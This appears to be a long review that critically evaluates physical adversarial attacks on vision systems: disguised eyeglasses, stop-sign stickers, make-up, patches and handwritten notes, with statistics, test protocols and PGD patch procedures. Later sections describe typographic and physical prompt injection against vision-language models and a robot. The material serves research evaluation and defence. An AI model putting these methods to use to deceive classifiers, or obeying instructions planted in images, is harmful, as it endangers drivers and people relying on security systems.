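Here d₁ is the change that makes the discriminator more likely to accept the pattern as real, and d₂ is the change that increases the recognizer's error. The researchers scale both to the same length before combining them. They set κ to 0.25, which gives fooling the recognizer three times the weight of looking real. Training stops once the pattern fools the recognizer, or after one pass through the data, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

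The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States for the human study and told them that the team was developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 attack patterns in random order and labeled each one as real or algorithmically generated. The frames differed only in colouring.

| First group and second group | First marked real | Second marked real | Odds ratio |
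|---|---|---|---|
| Real designs; all patterns from the generative method | 61% | 47% | 1.71 |
| Generative method; 2016 attack (both digital) | 49% | 31% | 2.19 |
| Generative method; 2016 attack with a limit on colour changes (both digital) | 49% | 30% | 2.24 |
| Generative method; 2016 attack (both designed for printing) | 45% | 34% | 1.59 |

The first odds ratio, published as 1.71, compares how often participants marked real designs and generated patterns as real. They marked 61 percent of the real designs as real, which gives odds of 0.61/0.39, or 1.56. They marked 47 percent of the generated patterns as real, which gives odds of 0.47/0.53, or 0.89. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.76. Rounding explains the difference from the published figure, since percentages that round to 61 and 47 can give any ratio from about 1.69 to 1.84.

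The ratio of the two percentages is 1.30, so participants were 1.30 times as likely to mark a real design as real. Sharif and colleagues say 1.71 times as likely, but 1.71 is the odds ratio.

The generative method clearly improved on the 2016 attack, but the digital comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the researchers ran the older attack without its penalties for abrupt colour changes and unprintable colours. The comparison of patterns designed for printing, 45 against 34 percent, is fairer.

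Limiting how far each colour could change did not make the older patterns look more real. Participants marked 30 percent of them as real with the limit and 31 percent without it. All the frames covered the same area, so neither area nor the size of the colour change explains why some patterns were more convincing than others.

Participants mistook 39 percent of the real designs for generated ones, so an attack pattern can pass without being judged real nearly 100 percent of the time. The most convincing 26 percent of the digital generative patterns were judged real as often, on average, as the more convincing half of the real designs. The same was true of the most convincing 14 percent of the patterns designed for printing. An attacker can pick the most convincing of many patterns, so averages over all of them may underrate the attack.

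An important limitation of the study is that participants judged only whether a flat image of a frame came from an algorithm. They did not see the glasses on a face, and nobody asked them whether the wearer seemed to be doing anything wrong. A person can think a pair of glasses ugly or computer-designed without suspecting an attack. However, the participants were looking for generated patterns, which a passer-by would have no reason to do.

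### Ratings of altered cars

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed people the altered object in a scene. Its dataset, PAN, contains 2,688 images of cars from a driving simulator. The images cover five attacks and two harmless controls: an unaltered car and one with ordinary decorative paint. Each of the seven appears in 384 combinations of background, light, viewing angle and distance.

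The 126 participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while a device tracked their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 320 images, and each image received ratings from at least ten people.

The most natural attack scored 2.77 on average, compared with 3.93 for the unaltered cars. Even the unaltered cars scored more than a point below the maximum, possibly because the whole scene was simulated, so the attack's score is best compared with theirs.

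One of the five attacks was AdvCam, which had done well in the study by Duan and colleagues but scored below 2.77 in PAN. The two results are compatible because the studies used different objects and asked different questions. Duan and colleagues altered photographs of everyday objects, taking the style from another picture in the same category. In PAN, the patterns on the cars imitated pictures such as a cartoon character or a cat. Duan and colleagues also showed participants only altered images, so we cannot tell how far 80.7 percent is from the score of an ordinary photograph.

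Choosing a favourable light, angle or distance improved naturalness ratings by up to 34.73 percent, and the attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. The UPC attack looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam could look more natural from 10 metres. A single photograph in a paper is therefore weak evidence of stealth, because the researchers may have picked a view that suits their attack.

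Participants gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or focused more on the car. Gaze could be a useful measure of attention, but people may also look longer at something they find attractive. One of the attacks, DAS, was meant to avoid human attention, yet Li and colleagues found no distinctive gaze pattern for it.

They also surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 emphasized how natural or stealthy their attack was. Eleven of the 20 reported no experiment to support this claim. Five tested it on people, using very different procedures.

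### What stealth costs the attacker

Requiring a pattern to look ordinary rules out some of the patterns that would fool the classifier best. In a 2016 test by Sharif and colleagues, one man could not escape recognition by one of the models when he wore eyeglass frames that covered about 6 percent of the image. He succeeded in most photographs after they enlarged the frames to 10 percent, "at the cost of decreased inconspicuousness". They suspected that he was difficult to disguise because he was the only person wearing glasses in that model's training photographs.

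Designs that have to work for many people also look less real. When Sharif and colleagues trained one generator on a large number of faces, it began to produce patterns that did not resemble eyeglasses. They then sorted the faces into groups of ten similar people and trained a generator for each, which they thought helped. But participants in the human study marked only 38 percent of the shared patterns as real, compared with 52 percent of those made for one person. When the pattern also had to evade a program that detects attacks, the share marked as real fell from 49 to 43 percent.

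The researchers had some choice in how to balance stealth against success. For the physical tests, they sampled 48 patterns from each generator and printed the one that fooled the model best. An attacker worried that a guard might notice could instead pick the most ordinary-looking pattern and accept a lower success rate. An evaluator should check that a paper's figures for stealth and success refer to the same pattern.

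The same check is necessary when a paper tests printed objects as well as image files. People judged PGD images natural 77.3 percent of the time, but those were digital images in which each pixel value could change by at most 16. To make the classifier mistake a printed wood texture for a street sign, Duan and colleagues had to raise that limit to 128. The 77.3 percent figure therefore does not apply to the printed texture, which they describe as much less stealthy than AdvCam's.

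A similar trade-off appears with traffic signs. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), researchers pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. Visible alterations generally fooled the six models more often than inconspicuous ones.

Better methods can reduce how much the success rate drops when an attack is made less suspicious. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies posters that a traffic-sign detector mistakes for a real sign. People would easily recognize a poster with the word "STOP" on it as a fake sign, so an attacker would prefer to omit the word. In simulated tests on eight detectors, an older method had an average success rate of 45.8 percent with the word and 15.3 percent without it. The new method, DiffSign,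 reached 82.7 percent without the word. It uses an image generator to replace the familiar features of a sign with something else, such as a painted ghost.

### Recent claims about traffic signs

DiffSign asked 121 participants whether the picture of a sign was likely to appear in daily life. This comes closer to measuring suspiciousness than a pixel measurement does, but people filling in a questionnaire have time to study the picture and know that something may be wrong with it.

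Ji and colleagues write that their edge patches achieve "effective concealment from human perception", but they did not test this on people. They rely on scores that compare the altered image with the original, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The edge patches scored 0.929 on average, while a plain adversarial patch scored 0.959. By this measure, the plain patch is stealthier, although Duan and colleagues' participants judged such patches natural only 19 percent of the time.

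The patch probably scored high because it was small. It measured 24 by 24 pixels in an image of 128 by 128, or 3.5 percent of the area. SSIM averages over the whole image, so the untouched 96.5 percent raises the score however garish the patch is. SSIM therefore has the same weakness as the rule about a small area.

Their limit on colour differences is also generous. They penalize a patch only when its colour differs from the surroundings by more than 12 units, and on the scale they cite, differences between 10 and 49 are "clearly noticeable and easily distinguishable". The penalty compares average colours, so black and white stripes could match a grey border. Their other penalties, on texture and smoothness, make this less likely.

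Neither of these studies tested drivers, and the PAN participants looked at still images of cars. A driver sees a sign while doing something else and has no reason to look for a fake, so he or she might be more likely to miss an altered sign. But drivers also depend on signs, so they might notice a change that someone at a screen would overlook. A test in a driving simulator could settle this without altering a sign on a public road.

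### Whether the attacker needs stealth

Gilmer and colleagues object that many papers take the need for stealth for granted. They set out five possible limits on the attacker, from the strictest to the loosest:

1. The attacker has to start from a given input, and no human may be able to detect the change.
2. The attacker has to start from a given input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still show that person.
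3. The attacker may use any input that looks real to a human.
4. The attacker may use any input with the right kind of content, such as any picture of a cat.
5. The attacker may use anything at all.

The low-suspiciousness criterion is closest to the third. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers should justify their choice of limit with a realistic case, and they use a voice assistant to show how hard this can be. An attacker hides a command to unlock a door in an advertisement so that people in the room hear nothing strange. If the assistant then confirms the command aloud, those people will be alerted anyway, and an attacker who doesn't mind that has little reason to disguise the command. Similarly, a car that drives through a stop sign may cause alarm even if the stickers on the sign look innocent.

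They add that if an attacker can reach the same goal more easily without causing a labeling error, research on adversarial examples may be missing what matters for that system's security. Their earlier examples of the bag over the sign and the fallen sign illustrate this.

The 2016 argument that unobtrusive attacks last longer and are easier to deny survives this objection, because people can know that something went wrong without knowing why. After a crash, investigators who see ordinary-looking graffiti may blame the software and leave the sign as it is, whereas they would certainly notice and remove a bag over the sign. However, Sharif and colleagues did not measure how much longer unobtrusive attacks last, and blaming a software mistake becomes less convincing each time somebody does it.

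In 2019, Sharif and colleagues accepted that stealth may be unnecessary for some attacks, such as unlocking a stolen phone, but considered it important where human operators monitor the cameras, as at airports. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to conceal identity, consider that suspicion, unwanted attention and legal trouble determine whether people can use a wearable device in public, whatever its success rate. That is reasonable for someone who wants privacy every day, but less relevant to a burglar who needs to get through one unattended door.

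The need for stealth therefore depends on how long the attack has to last and whether anyone could stop it in time. A longer attack is harder to keep from raising suspicion because more people are likely to see it. If each of N observers has an independent probability p of becoming suspicious, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1 percent, this is 1 percent for one guard but 95 percent for 300 passers-by, so stickers on a busy road need to be far less suspicious to each person than glasses worn past a single guard.

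### A protocol for testing suspiciousness

A convincing test would recreate what the relevant people see and compare the attack with ordinary objects.

1. Choose the observers from the threat model. For a street sign, these are drivers, pedestrians and the people who maintain signs. For a checkpoint, they are guards and camera operators. Students at a screen are a poor substitute for trained guards.
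2. Show each group what it would see in practice. Bystanders should see the printed object at a realistic distance and in realistic light. Operators should see recorded video at its normal resolution, together with the classifier's answer if their screen displays it.
3. Match the viewing time to the site. Li and colleagues chose 2.5 seconds to record people's gaze without tiring them, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 35 metres in that time. Operators who can replay a video should be able to replay it in the test.
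4. Include several controls. For a sign, these would be a clean sign, one with real graffiti, and one with a harmless pattern of the same size and colours as the attack. A crude attack, such as a sign with a bag over it, would show whether participants were paying attention.
5. Begin with an open question, such as "Did you notice anything unusual?", before mentioning attacks. Then ask what participants think explains it, and whether they would report or remove it. Since the first question puts people on their guard, each participant can answer it without warning only once.
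6. Test deniability separately. Tell participants that the classifier made a mistake, show them the object, and ask whether they believe an innocent explanation.
7. Compare the answers for the attack with those for the controls, and report the number of participants. If none of 60 people becomes suspicious, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the true rate is still 4.9 percent. That may be good enough for an attack on a checkpoint with one guard, but it cannot show that an altered sign would go unnoticed on a busy road.

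## Criterion three: checking that the classifier is fooled

Even a well-made, ordinary-looking pattern is harmless if the classifier still labels the object correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore require that an attack "causes misclassification". This wording doesn't specify which wrong labels count, which photographs the test includes, how confident the classifier must be, or what the experimenters compare the result with. Depending on these choices, the same photographs can make an attack look perfect or useless.

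### Which wrong label, in which photographs

In their laboratory test, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They calculated the success rate using only the positions from which the model also classified a clean sign correctly.

For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and drove straight towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour (32 km/h). They started recording about 250 feet (76 metres) away and classified every tenth frame. They did the same with a clean sign, which the US model classified correctly in every frame.

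The researchers had trained both classifiers themselves. The US model recognized 17 common American signs. The German model recognized German signs, except that the researchers had replaced the German stop signs with American ones. The attacks were meant to make the classifiers label stop signs as "Speed Limit 45" or "Speed Limit 80" and a right-turn sign as "Stop".

| Altered sign and model | Target label, laboratory | Any wrong label, laboratory | Target label with probability of at least 0.85, laboratory | Target label, drive-by |
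|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign poster, US model | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-style lettering, US model | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 | Not reported |
| Stop sign with black and white blocks, US model | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with black and white blocks, German model | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign poster, US model | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | Not reported |

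Eykholt and colleagues report the targeted rates. The two columns in between come from counting the labels and probabilities they published for each position.

The attack on the right-turn sign has two valid success rates, depending on whether only the attacker's target label counts or any wrong label does. The model called the sign a stop sign from 11 positions and gave it another wrong label from the other four, so the targeted success rate was 73 percent. But a car that needed to know about the turn would have been misinformed every time. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), defines the success rate as the share of correctly recognized items that lose their correct label under attack. By that definition, the attack would be 100 percent successful.

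Cropping also affects the measured success rate. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand to match the clean pictures used to compute the pattern. When they cropped the pictures of the block stickers semi-randomly, keeping most or all of the sign in view, the targeted rate fell from 100 to 70 percent for the US model and from 80 to 60 percent for the German one. The rates for any wrong label were 90 and 100 percent. A moving car would not rely on hand cropping, so the semi-random figures are probably closer to what a working system would produce. However, poor cropping may have caused some of the errors, and the researchers give no figure for clean signs cropped in the same way.

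### How confident the classifier has to be

If we count every photograph in which the target label came first, the block stickers succeeded at 15 positions against the US model and 12 against the German one. If the label also needs a probability of at least 0.85, those counts fall to 0 and 10, because the US model never gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability above 0.79 for these stickers. A threshold of 0.85 might also make the US model reject many clean signs, so an operator would have to test for that before relying on it.

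Sharif and colleagues did run such a test for face recognition in 2016. Their smaller model knew ten people. With a threshold of 0.85, it never mistook one unaltered face for another and still accepted 92.31 percent of correct identifications. For a model that knew 143 people, they chose a threshold of 0.90. They then rescored the photographs of three wearers in their printed frames:

| Wearer and target | People known to the model | Labeled as the target | Labeled as the target above the threshold |
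|---|---|---|---|
| Man as Milla Jovovich | 10 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Woman as a male colleague | 10 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Second man as Clive Owen | 10 | 16.13% | 0% |
| Man as John Malkovich | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| Woman as Colin Powell | 143 | 16.22% | 0% |
| Second man as Carson Daly | 143 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold lowered the mean success rate from 68 to 54 percent, but its effect varied widely across the six attempts. Two succeeded every time with or without it. The impersonation of Milla Jovovich went from usually succeeding to failing slightly more than half the time, and two others no longer succeeded at all.

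Sharif and colleagues suggest that a success rate of about one in six may be enough to get past a door that allows unlimited attempts. That is true only if the door's classifier has no confidence threshold, or a much lower one.

A threshold has the opposite effect on dodging. For the man who needed larger frames, the software gave the wrong name in 80 percent of the photographs. With a threshold, it would also give no name for any remaining photograph where its confidence was too low, so his success rate could only stay the same or rise. A strict threshold therefore makes it harder to enter a building as somebody else, but easier to pass a watch-list camera without being recognized.

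### When failed targets drop out

In their 2019 follow-up, Sharif and colleagues tested eyeglasses made with their newer, generative method on the same three researchers. Each wearer tried to fool four networks while moving their head, and the team classified about 75 video frames per attempt. The new eyeglasses prevented recognition in an average of 97 percent of video frames, compared with 67 percent for the 2016 method. For impersonation, the paper reports averages of 70 percent for the new method and 31 percent for the old one, although its 12 individual results for the new method average 68 percent.

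Almost all the improvement in dodging came from one man, the same one who had needed larger eyeglass frames in 2016. When he was the wearer, the older method never fooled three of the networks and fooled the fourth in 36 percent of video frames. For the other two wearers, it already succeeded in 82 to 100 percent of video frames. The newer method is therefore much better for a person who is hard to disguise, but the averages overstate how much it helped the other two wearers.

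The impersonation figure has a more serious problem. When an attempt failed, usually because the pattern contained extreme colours that did not print well, the researchers picked another target at random and tried again. They went through 22 targets to obtain the 12 results. Counting the ten abandoned targets as complete failures would lower the mean from 68 to about 37 percent. The researchers also compared the older and newer methods only on the 12 remaining targets, which favours the newer one.

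Replacing targets is realistic if the intruder can pass as any of several employees. The experimenters should then count it as a success when the classifier accepts the intruder as any authorized person, and report how many pairs of glasses the intruder had to make. If the intruder must pass as one particular person, they should count every abandoned target as a failure.

The paper also defines success in two ways. In its digital tests, an impersonation counted as a success only if the target's probability exceeded 0.92. In its physical tests, the target only had to be the most probable label, and the paper separately reports the share of frames with high confidence. That share averages 37 percent over the 12 reported targets, or about 20 percent if the abandoned targets count as failures.

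### What the pattern adds

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues checked that their models worked normally by photographing the wearers without the frames, and the models recognized them every time. This rules out a model that cannot recognize the wearers, but the researchers report no physical test with ordinary glasses of the same size, so their results don't show how much of the dodging was due to the computed pattern. This matters less for impersonation, since ordinary glasses are unlikely to make a model repeatedly choose one particular stranger.

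Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) included the missing kind of control in their make-up study, *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*. They computed where to apply everyday cosmetics so that a face-recognition system would fail to identify the wearer. They designed the make-up on one face-recognition model and tested it on another, so the attacker did not need access to the system under attack.

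Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked down a corridor past two cameras three times, once without make-up, once with random make-up and once with the computed make-up. A make-up artist applied both designs. The random make-up was slightly more intense on average, which makes it a demanding control. Among frames in which the software found a face, it recognized the person in 47.57 percent without make-up, 33.73 percent with random make-up and 1.22 percent with the computed make-up.

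An attacker could describe this as a success rate of 98.78 percent, the share of frames in which the computed make-up prevented recognition. But the system also failed to recognize bare faces in 52.43 percent of frames. The attack gain allows for these ordinary failures:

attack gain = success rate with the pattern − failure rate without it

For a targeted attack, the second term is the rate at which the classifier gives the target label without the pattern.

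| Comparison | Calculation | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random make-up and none | 66.27 − 52.43 | 13.84 percentage points |
| Computed make-up and none | 98.78 − 52.43 | 46.35 percentage points |
| Computed make-up and random | 98.78 − 66.27 | 32.51 percentage points |

Wearing the make-up produces a gain of 46.35 points. The computation contributes 32.51 of those points, and random make-up of similar strength would provide the rest, about 30 percent of the total effect.

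The gain cannot exceed the recognition rate without the attack, which was only 47.57 percent here. The computed make-up removed about 97 percent of the recognitions (the gain divided by that rate), so the attack was stronger than it might seem from the gain of 46 points.

The control also has to be physical. When Guetta and colleagues added random make-up digitally to frontal photographs, the model still recognized all 20 people. Random make-up lowered the recognition rate only in the corridor, where the angles were awkward and the light changed.

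Its effect also varied greatly between people. With random make-up, the rate fell from 34.74 to 4.39 percent for one woman and rose from 49.52 to 54.46 percent for another. Each person walked only once in each condition, so chance may explain part of these differences. A control on a single volunteer would therefore be of little use.

### Which classifiers count as state of the art

Some of the classifiers attacked in early work were weaker than the phrase "state-of-the-art" in the 2019 definition suggests. The US sign model that Eykholt and colleagues attacked had only four layers and mislabeled 9 percent of the clean signs in its test set. The face models from 2016 were closer to that standard. Sharif and colleagues built them on a 39-layer network that was among the best of its time, but they retrained its final part with only about 40 pictures per person.

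Many current systems use vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text. Some label a picture by measuring how well it matches each of several written descriptions, and others answer questions about a picture in a chat.

Because these models learn to read, an attacker can sometimes mislead them with a written word. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, traces such "typographic attacks" to 2021, when researchers found that a misleading label could override the object shown in a picture. They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. The attacker needs a pen and paper, but doesn't need a printer or access to the model, and doesn't have to search for a pattern.

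*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest physical test of this attack up to that time. Nine people wrote unrelated words on sticky notes, placed the notes beside objects and took 1,162 photographs with nine different phones. In one picture, a note reading "taxi" is next to a clock. As a control, the researchers covered the word in each picture with the colour of the note. The note stayed in view, so the attack gain, which is the difference in accuracy with and without the word, shows the effect of the word alone.

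Each model had to choose between the real object and the written word. Across 99 models of the matching type, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. The table shows the results for one of these models, a version of CLIP, and for five chat models:

| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible | Attack gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
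| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Handwritten notes therefore meet the misclassification criterion easily for some models and barely for others. Westerhoff and colleagues found that chat models with larger language components tended to resist the notes better, although the 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model, which lost 14 points. Newer models did not always resist better either. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, did worse than the tested version of GPT-4o, from August 2024. Larger notes were more effective.

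The two-choice question probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because the only wrong answer was the word on the note. A model free to reply in its own words might have described a clock with a note beside it. All the models in the test are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures should not be applied to newer models.

Work in 2026 has moved towards more realistic settings. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) uses stickers with words on them to attack a household robot. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, SceneTAP, which chooses the wording, font and position of text to fit the scene. These texts still misled models after researchers printed and photographed them. The same paper cautions that existing methods often depend on a particular task, question or model and become unreliable when physical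 conditions vary.

Written text can also act as an instruction that replaces the user's task, as in the attacks *QuISE* points to. A robot might then identify every object correctly and still do the wrong thing, and an evaluator who tested only for misclassification would miss this.

### Traffic signs in cars on sale

A classifier in a laboratory differs from a finished product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool the sign recognition of a commercial car in real driving conditions. This showed that such attacks were possible, but a result for one system is little evidence of how common the weakness is.

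Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 but did not disclose which result belonged to which car. They aimed to hide a sign from the car rather than make the car mislabel it, so the study bears only indirectly on the misclassification criterion.

They recreated three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed the patterns on two publicly available sign detectors because they did not know the cars' software. They put the patterns on stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs on a rooftop car park and drove the cars towards the signs at 5 miles an hour (8 km/h). Some cars recognized only one type of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

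Only two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign, both from the same car and in all three runs. The other 28 failed in every run, and the cars recognized every clean sign. The average success rate was therefore 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for attacks on models unknown to the attacker.

Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the difference, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the original papers' tests on known models, their versions did about as well as the originals or better. The attack with the highest reported success rate against unknown models, 89.8 percent, failed on every car, while the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, with a reported rate of 18.9 percent, produced one of the two successes. Success rates on academic models were therefore a poor guide to which attacks would work on a car.

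The average of 6.67 percent comes from two combinations that always worked and 28 that never did, so it does not mean that an attacker has a 1 in 15 chance at any given sign. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out occasional success, because three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63 percent, at the 95 percent confidence limit. The 28 combinations that never worked are stronger evidence together than any one alone.

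### Why one wrong frame may not be enough

The way cars use the results of sign recognition may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored after a minute. These cars cleared a stop sign from memory, or displayed a new speed limit, only after passing that place.

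To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. Making a car see a sign that isn't there is much easier, since the attack needs to work only once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks, which were roughly 50 to 90 percent by the older measures, fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

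Other systems combine frames differently. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify a sample of frames and take a majority vote. Stickers that work in 84.8 percent of frames would succeed under that rule. If the car instead remembered the first stop sign it recognized, the same stickers could fail because the car might read the sign correctly in a few of the remaining 15.2 percent of frames. The corridor system in the make-up study raised an alert only after seven frames, to avoid false alarms. Over 100 frames, a recognition rate of 33.73 percent would give about 34 recognitions, enough for an alert, whereas a rate of 1.22 percent would give about one.

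The attack's chance of success depends on the rule for combining results across frames. Suppose a system examines ten frames and the attack succeeds in each with probability p, independently of the others. The attack succeeds overall with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10 if one frame is enough and p^10 if it has to work in every frame. For a majority vote, the probability is that of at least six successes.

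| Success rate per frame | One frame is enough | Majority vote | Every frame has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 82.5% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 37.7% | 0.1% |
| 85% | More than 99.9% | 99.0% | 19.7% |

A door that allows ten tries belongs in the column where one frame is enough, and a car that remembers signs belongs in the last column if the attacker wants to hide a sign. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view. If all ten frames always gave the same result, the overall rate would equal the rate per frame under any rule. Real systems lie between this extreme and full independence, so an evaluator should run the whole system and count how often it takes the wrong action.

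## Simulating stickers, frames and patches on digital images

Testing a whole system with printed objects takes a lot of work, so many researchers instead draw the sticker, frame or patch onto an existing image file. Wu and colleagues did this for all three of their attacks. Because their purpose was defence, they examined only the effect a pattern would have if it appeared in the image exactly as computed.

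Simulating an attack digitally is a sensible way to test a defence. If a printer dulled the colours and the attack then failed, the experimenters might wrongly credit the defence.

### Practical reasons for simulating

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for patches on traffic signs, describes real-world experiments as the most accurate method but too expensive to run on a large scale. Papers that use them usually test too few objects to support statistical conclusions. The results are also hard to compare because teams photograph objects from different angles and distances and in different light, and some use different printers.

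Physical tests of white-box attacks take even more work, because the attacker computes new patterns for each model. Wu and colleagues computed a separate sticker pattern for each of 40 stop-sign images. Testing five models with real stickers would take 200 sets of prints, and somebody would have to recreate the light and angle of the original picture each time. With image files, the light, angle and cropping are identical for every model.

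Simulation also gives researchers a wider choice of subjects. Sharif and colleagues could test printed glasses only on people who were present, so they trained two networks to recognize three members of their own team. In simulation they could also attack the network from which they had built those two, which could recognize 2,622 celebrities. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) also uses simulation instead of inviting a few volunteers, but its simulator renders the attack on a three-dimensional model of a face rather than just pasting a pattern onto a photograph.

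In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) drew stickers onto Street View pictures because altering real road signs "may be illegal or dangerous". Researchers can work on private ground instead, as Wang and colleagues did on their rooftop car park, but Yuan and Zhang point out that repeating a physical test along many camera paths is still laborious and hard to reproduce.

### The mask and the content inside it

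The simulation starts with a mask M, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the image. With the mask fixed, the attacker solves this problem:

maximize L(f(x + Mδ), y) over δ

As before, x is the image, y its correct label, f(x) the classifier's probabilities and L the loss. The content δ is a set of numbers to add to the pixel values, and Mδ is the pixel-by-pixel product of M and δ. The attacker therefore adds δ in full where M is 1 and leaves the image unchanged where M is 0.

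The formula sets no limit on the size of δ. The result only has to be a valid image, with values from 0 to 255. If a pixel on the sign has a red value of 180, the attacker can add up to 75 or subtract up to 180, and so reach any value on the scale. Adding δ inside the mask therefore has the same effect as replacing what was there, which is what an opaque sticker does. *CertMask* (2025), which proposes a defence, writes the attack as a replacement:

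x′ = r ⊙ z + (1 − r) ⊙ x

Here r is the mask, z is the new content and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If z is x + δ, this simplifies to x + r ⊙ δ, the same expression as above.

By contrast, an l_p-bounded attacker with an l_∞ limit of 8 can alter every pixel in the image but can move a red value of 180 only between 172 and 188.

The two kinds of limit allow changes of very different size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, three for each pixel. If every value changes by 8, the l_2 distance between the original and the altered image is 8 × √150,528, or about 3,100. Eyeglass frames cover only about 9,780 of those values, but each can change by at least 128, because any value from 0 to 255 is at least that far from one end of the range. The distance can then reach 128 × √9,780, or about 12,700. A model that resisted every change of up to 8 per value could still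 fail against the frames.

A mask is also stricter than an l_0 limit, which lets the attacker scatter the altered pixels over the image. The mask fixes their positions, usually in a few connected shapes that someone could cut out of paper.

To find the content, the attacker runs projected gradient descent (PGD) with the mask in place of the norm limit:

1. Fill the masked area with some starting content, such as a solid colour.
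2. Calculate how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss.
3. Set the results to zero outside the mask.
4. Move the values inside the mask a small step in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, lower the loss for the chosen label instead.
5. Bring any value below 0 or above 255 back to the nearest end of the scale.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. Sharif and colleagues stopped after 300, because further steps gained them little.

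The search for a sticker that has to work in the street is more demanding. For their stop sign, Eykholt and colleagues solved this problem:

minimize over δ: λ‖Mδ‖_p + NPS + E[J(f(x_i + T_i(Mδ)), y*)]

J is the loss for the target label y*, and E is its average over many photographs and artificially varied views x_i. T_i moves and turns the stickers to match the sign in each view. The first term, weighted by λ, penalizes large changes, and the second is the non-printability score. Wu and colleagues' formula keeps only the mask and the loss, so their search doesn't have to weaken the attack to make the pattern print well or work from several angles.

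### How Wu and colleagues set up the three attacks

| | Eyeglass frames | Stop-sign stickers | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 (50,176) | 32 × 32 (1,024) | 224 × 224 for faces |
| Area the attacker may change | 6.5%, about 3,260 pixels | A few small rectangles | 5% to 25%, about 2,510 to 12,540 pixels |
| Position | Fixed on the face | Fixed on the sign | Random |
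| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | One chosen label |
| Patterns | A new one for each image | A new one for each image | One for all images |

The frame simulations used the model that distinguishes ten people and a test set of 470 photographs. The frames' shape comes from the 2016 glasses.

The stop-sign images are tiny, so if a sign 76 centimetres wide fills the picture, each pixel covers about 2.4 centimetres of its width. A rectangle of 8 by 3 pixels takes up 2.3 percent of the image and would correspond to a sticker of about 19 by 7 centimetres. A printer could easily reproduce blocks that large, though perhaps not in every colour the search might choose.

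The patch follows the design by Brown and colleagues. In a face image, a patch covering 5 percent of the area measures about 50 by 50 pixels, and one covering 10 percent measures about 71 by 71. At 25 percent, it measures 112 by 112, half the image's width and height.

### What the attacks did to undefended models

Without an attack, the traffic-sign model labeled all 40 stop signs correctly. After two shorter searches for the sticker attack, it labeled 17 and 13 correctly, and after 1,000 steps it labeled 10 correctly, or 25 percent. Most of the drop came early, but accuracy was still falling as the searches grew longer, so more steps might have lowered it further. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attack steps used.

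A patch covering 10 percent of the image reduced the face model's accuracy from 99.30 to 41.21 percent. Neither percentage matches a whole number of the 470 test photographs, so the patch test probably used a somewhat different set, perhaps because tests of targeted attacks normally exclude pictures of the target.

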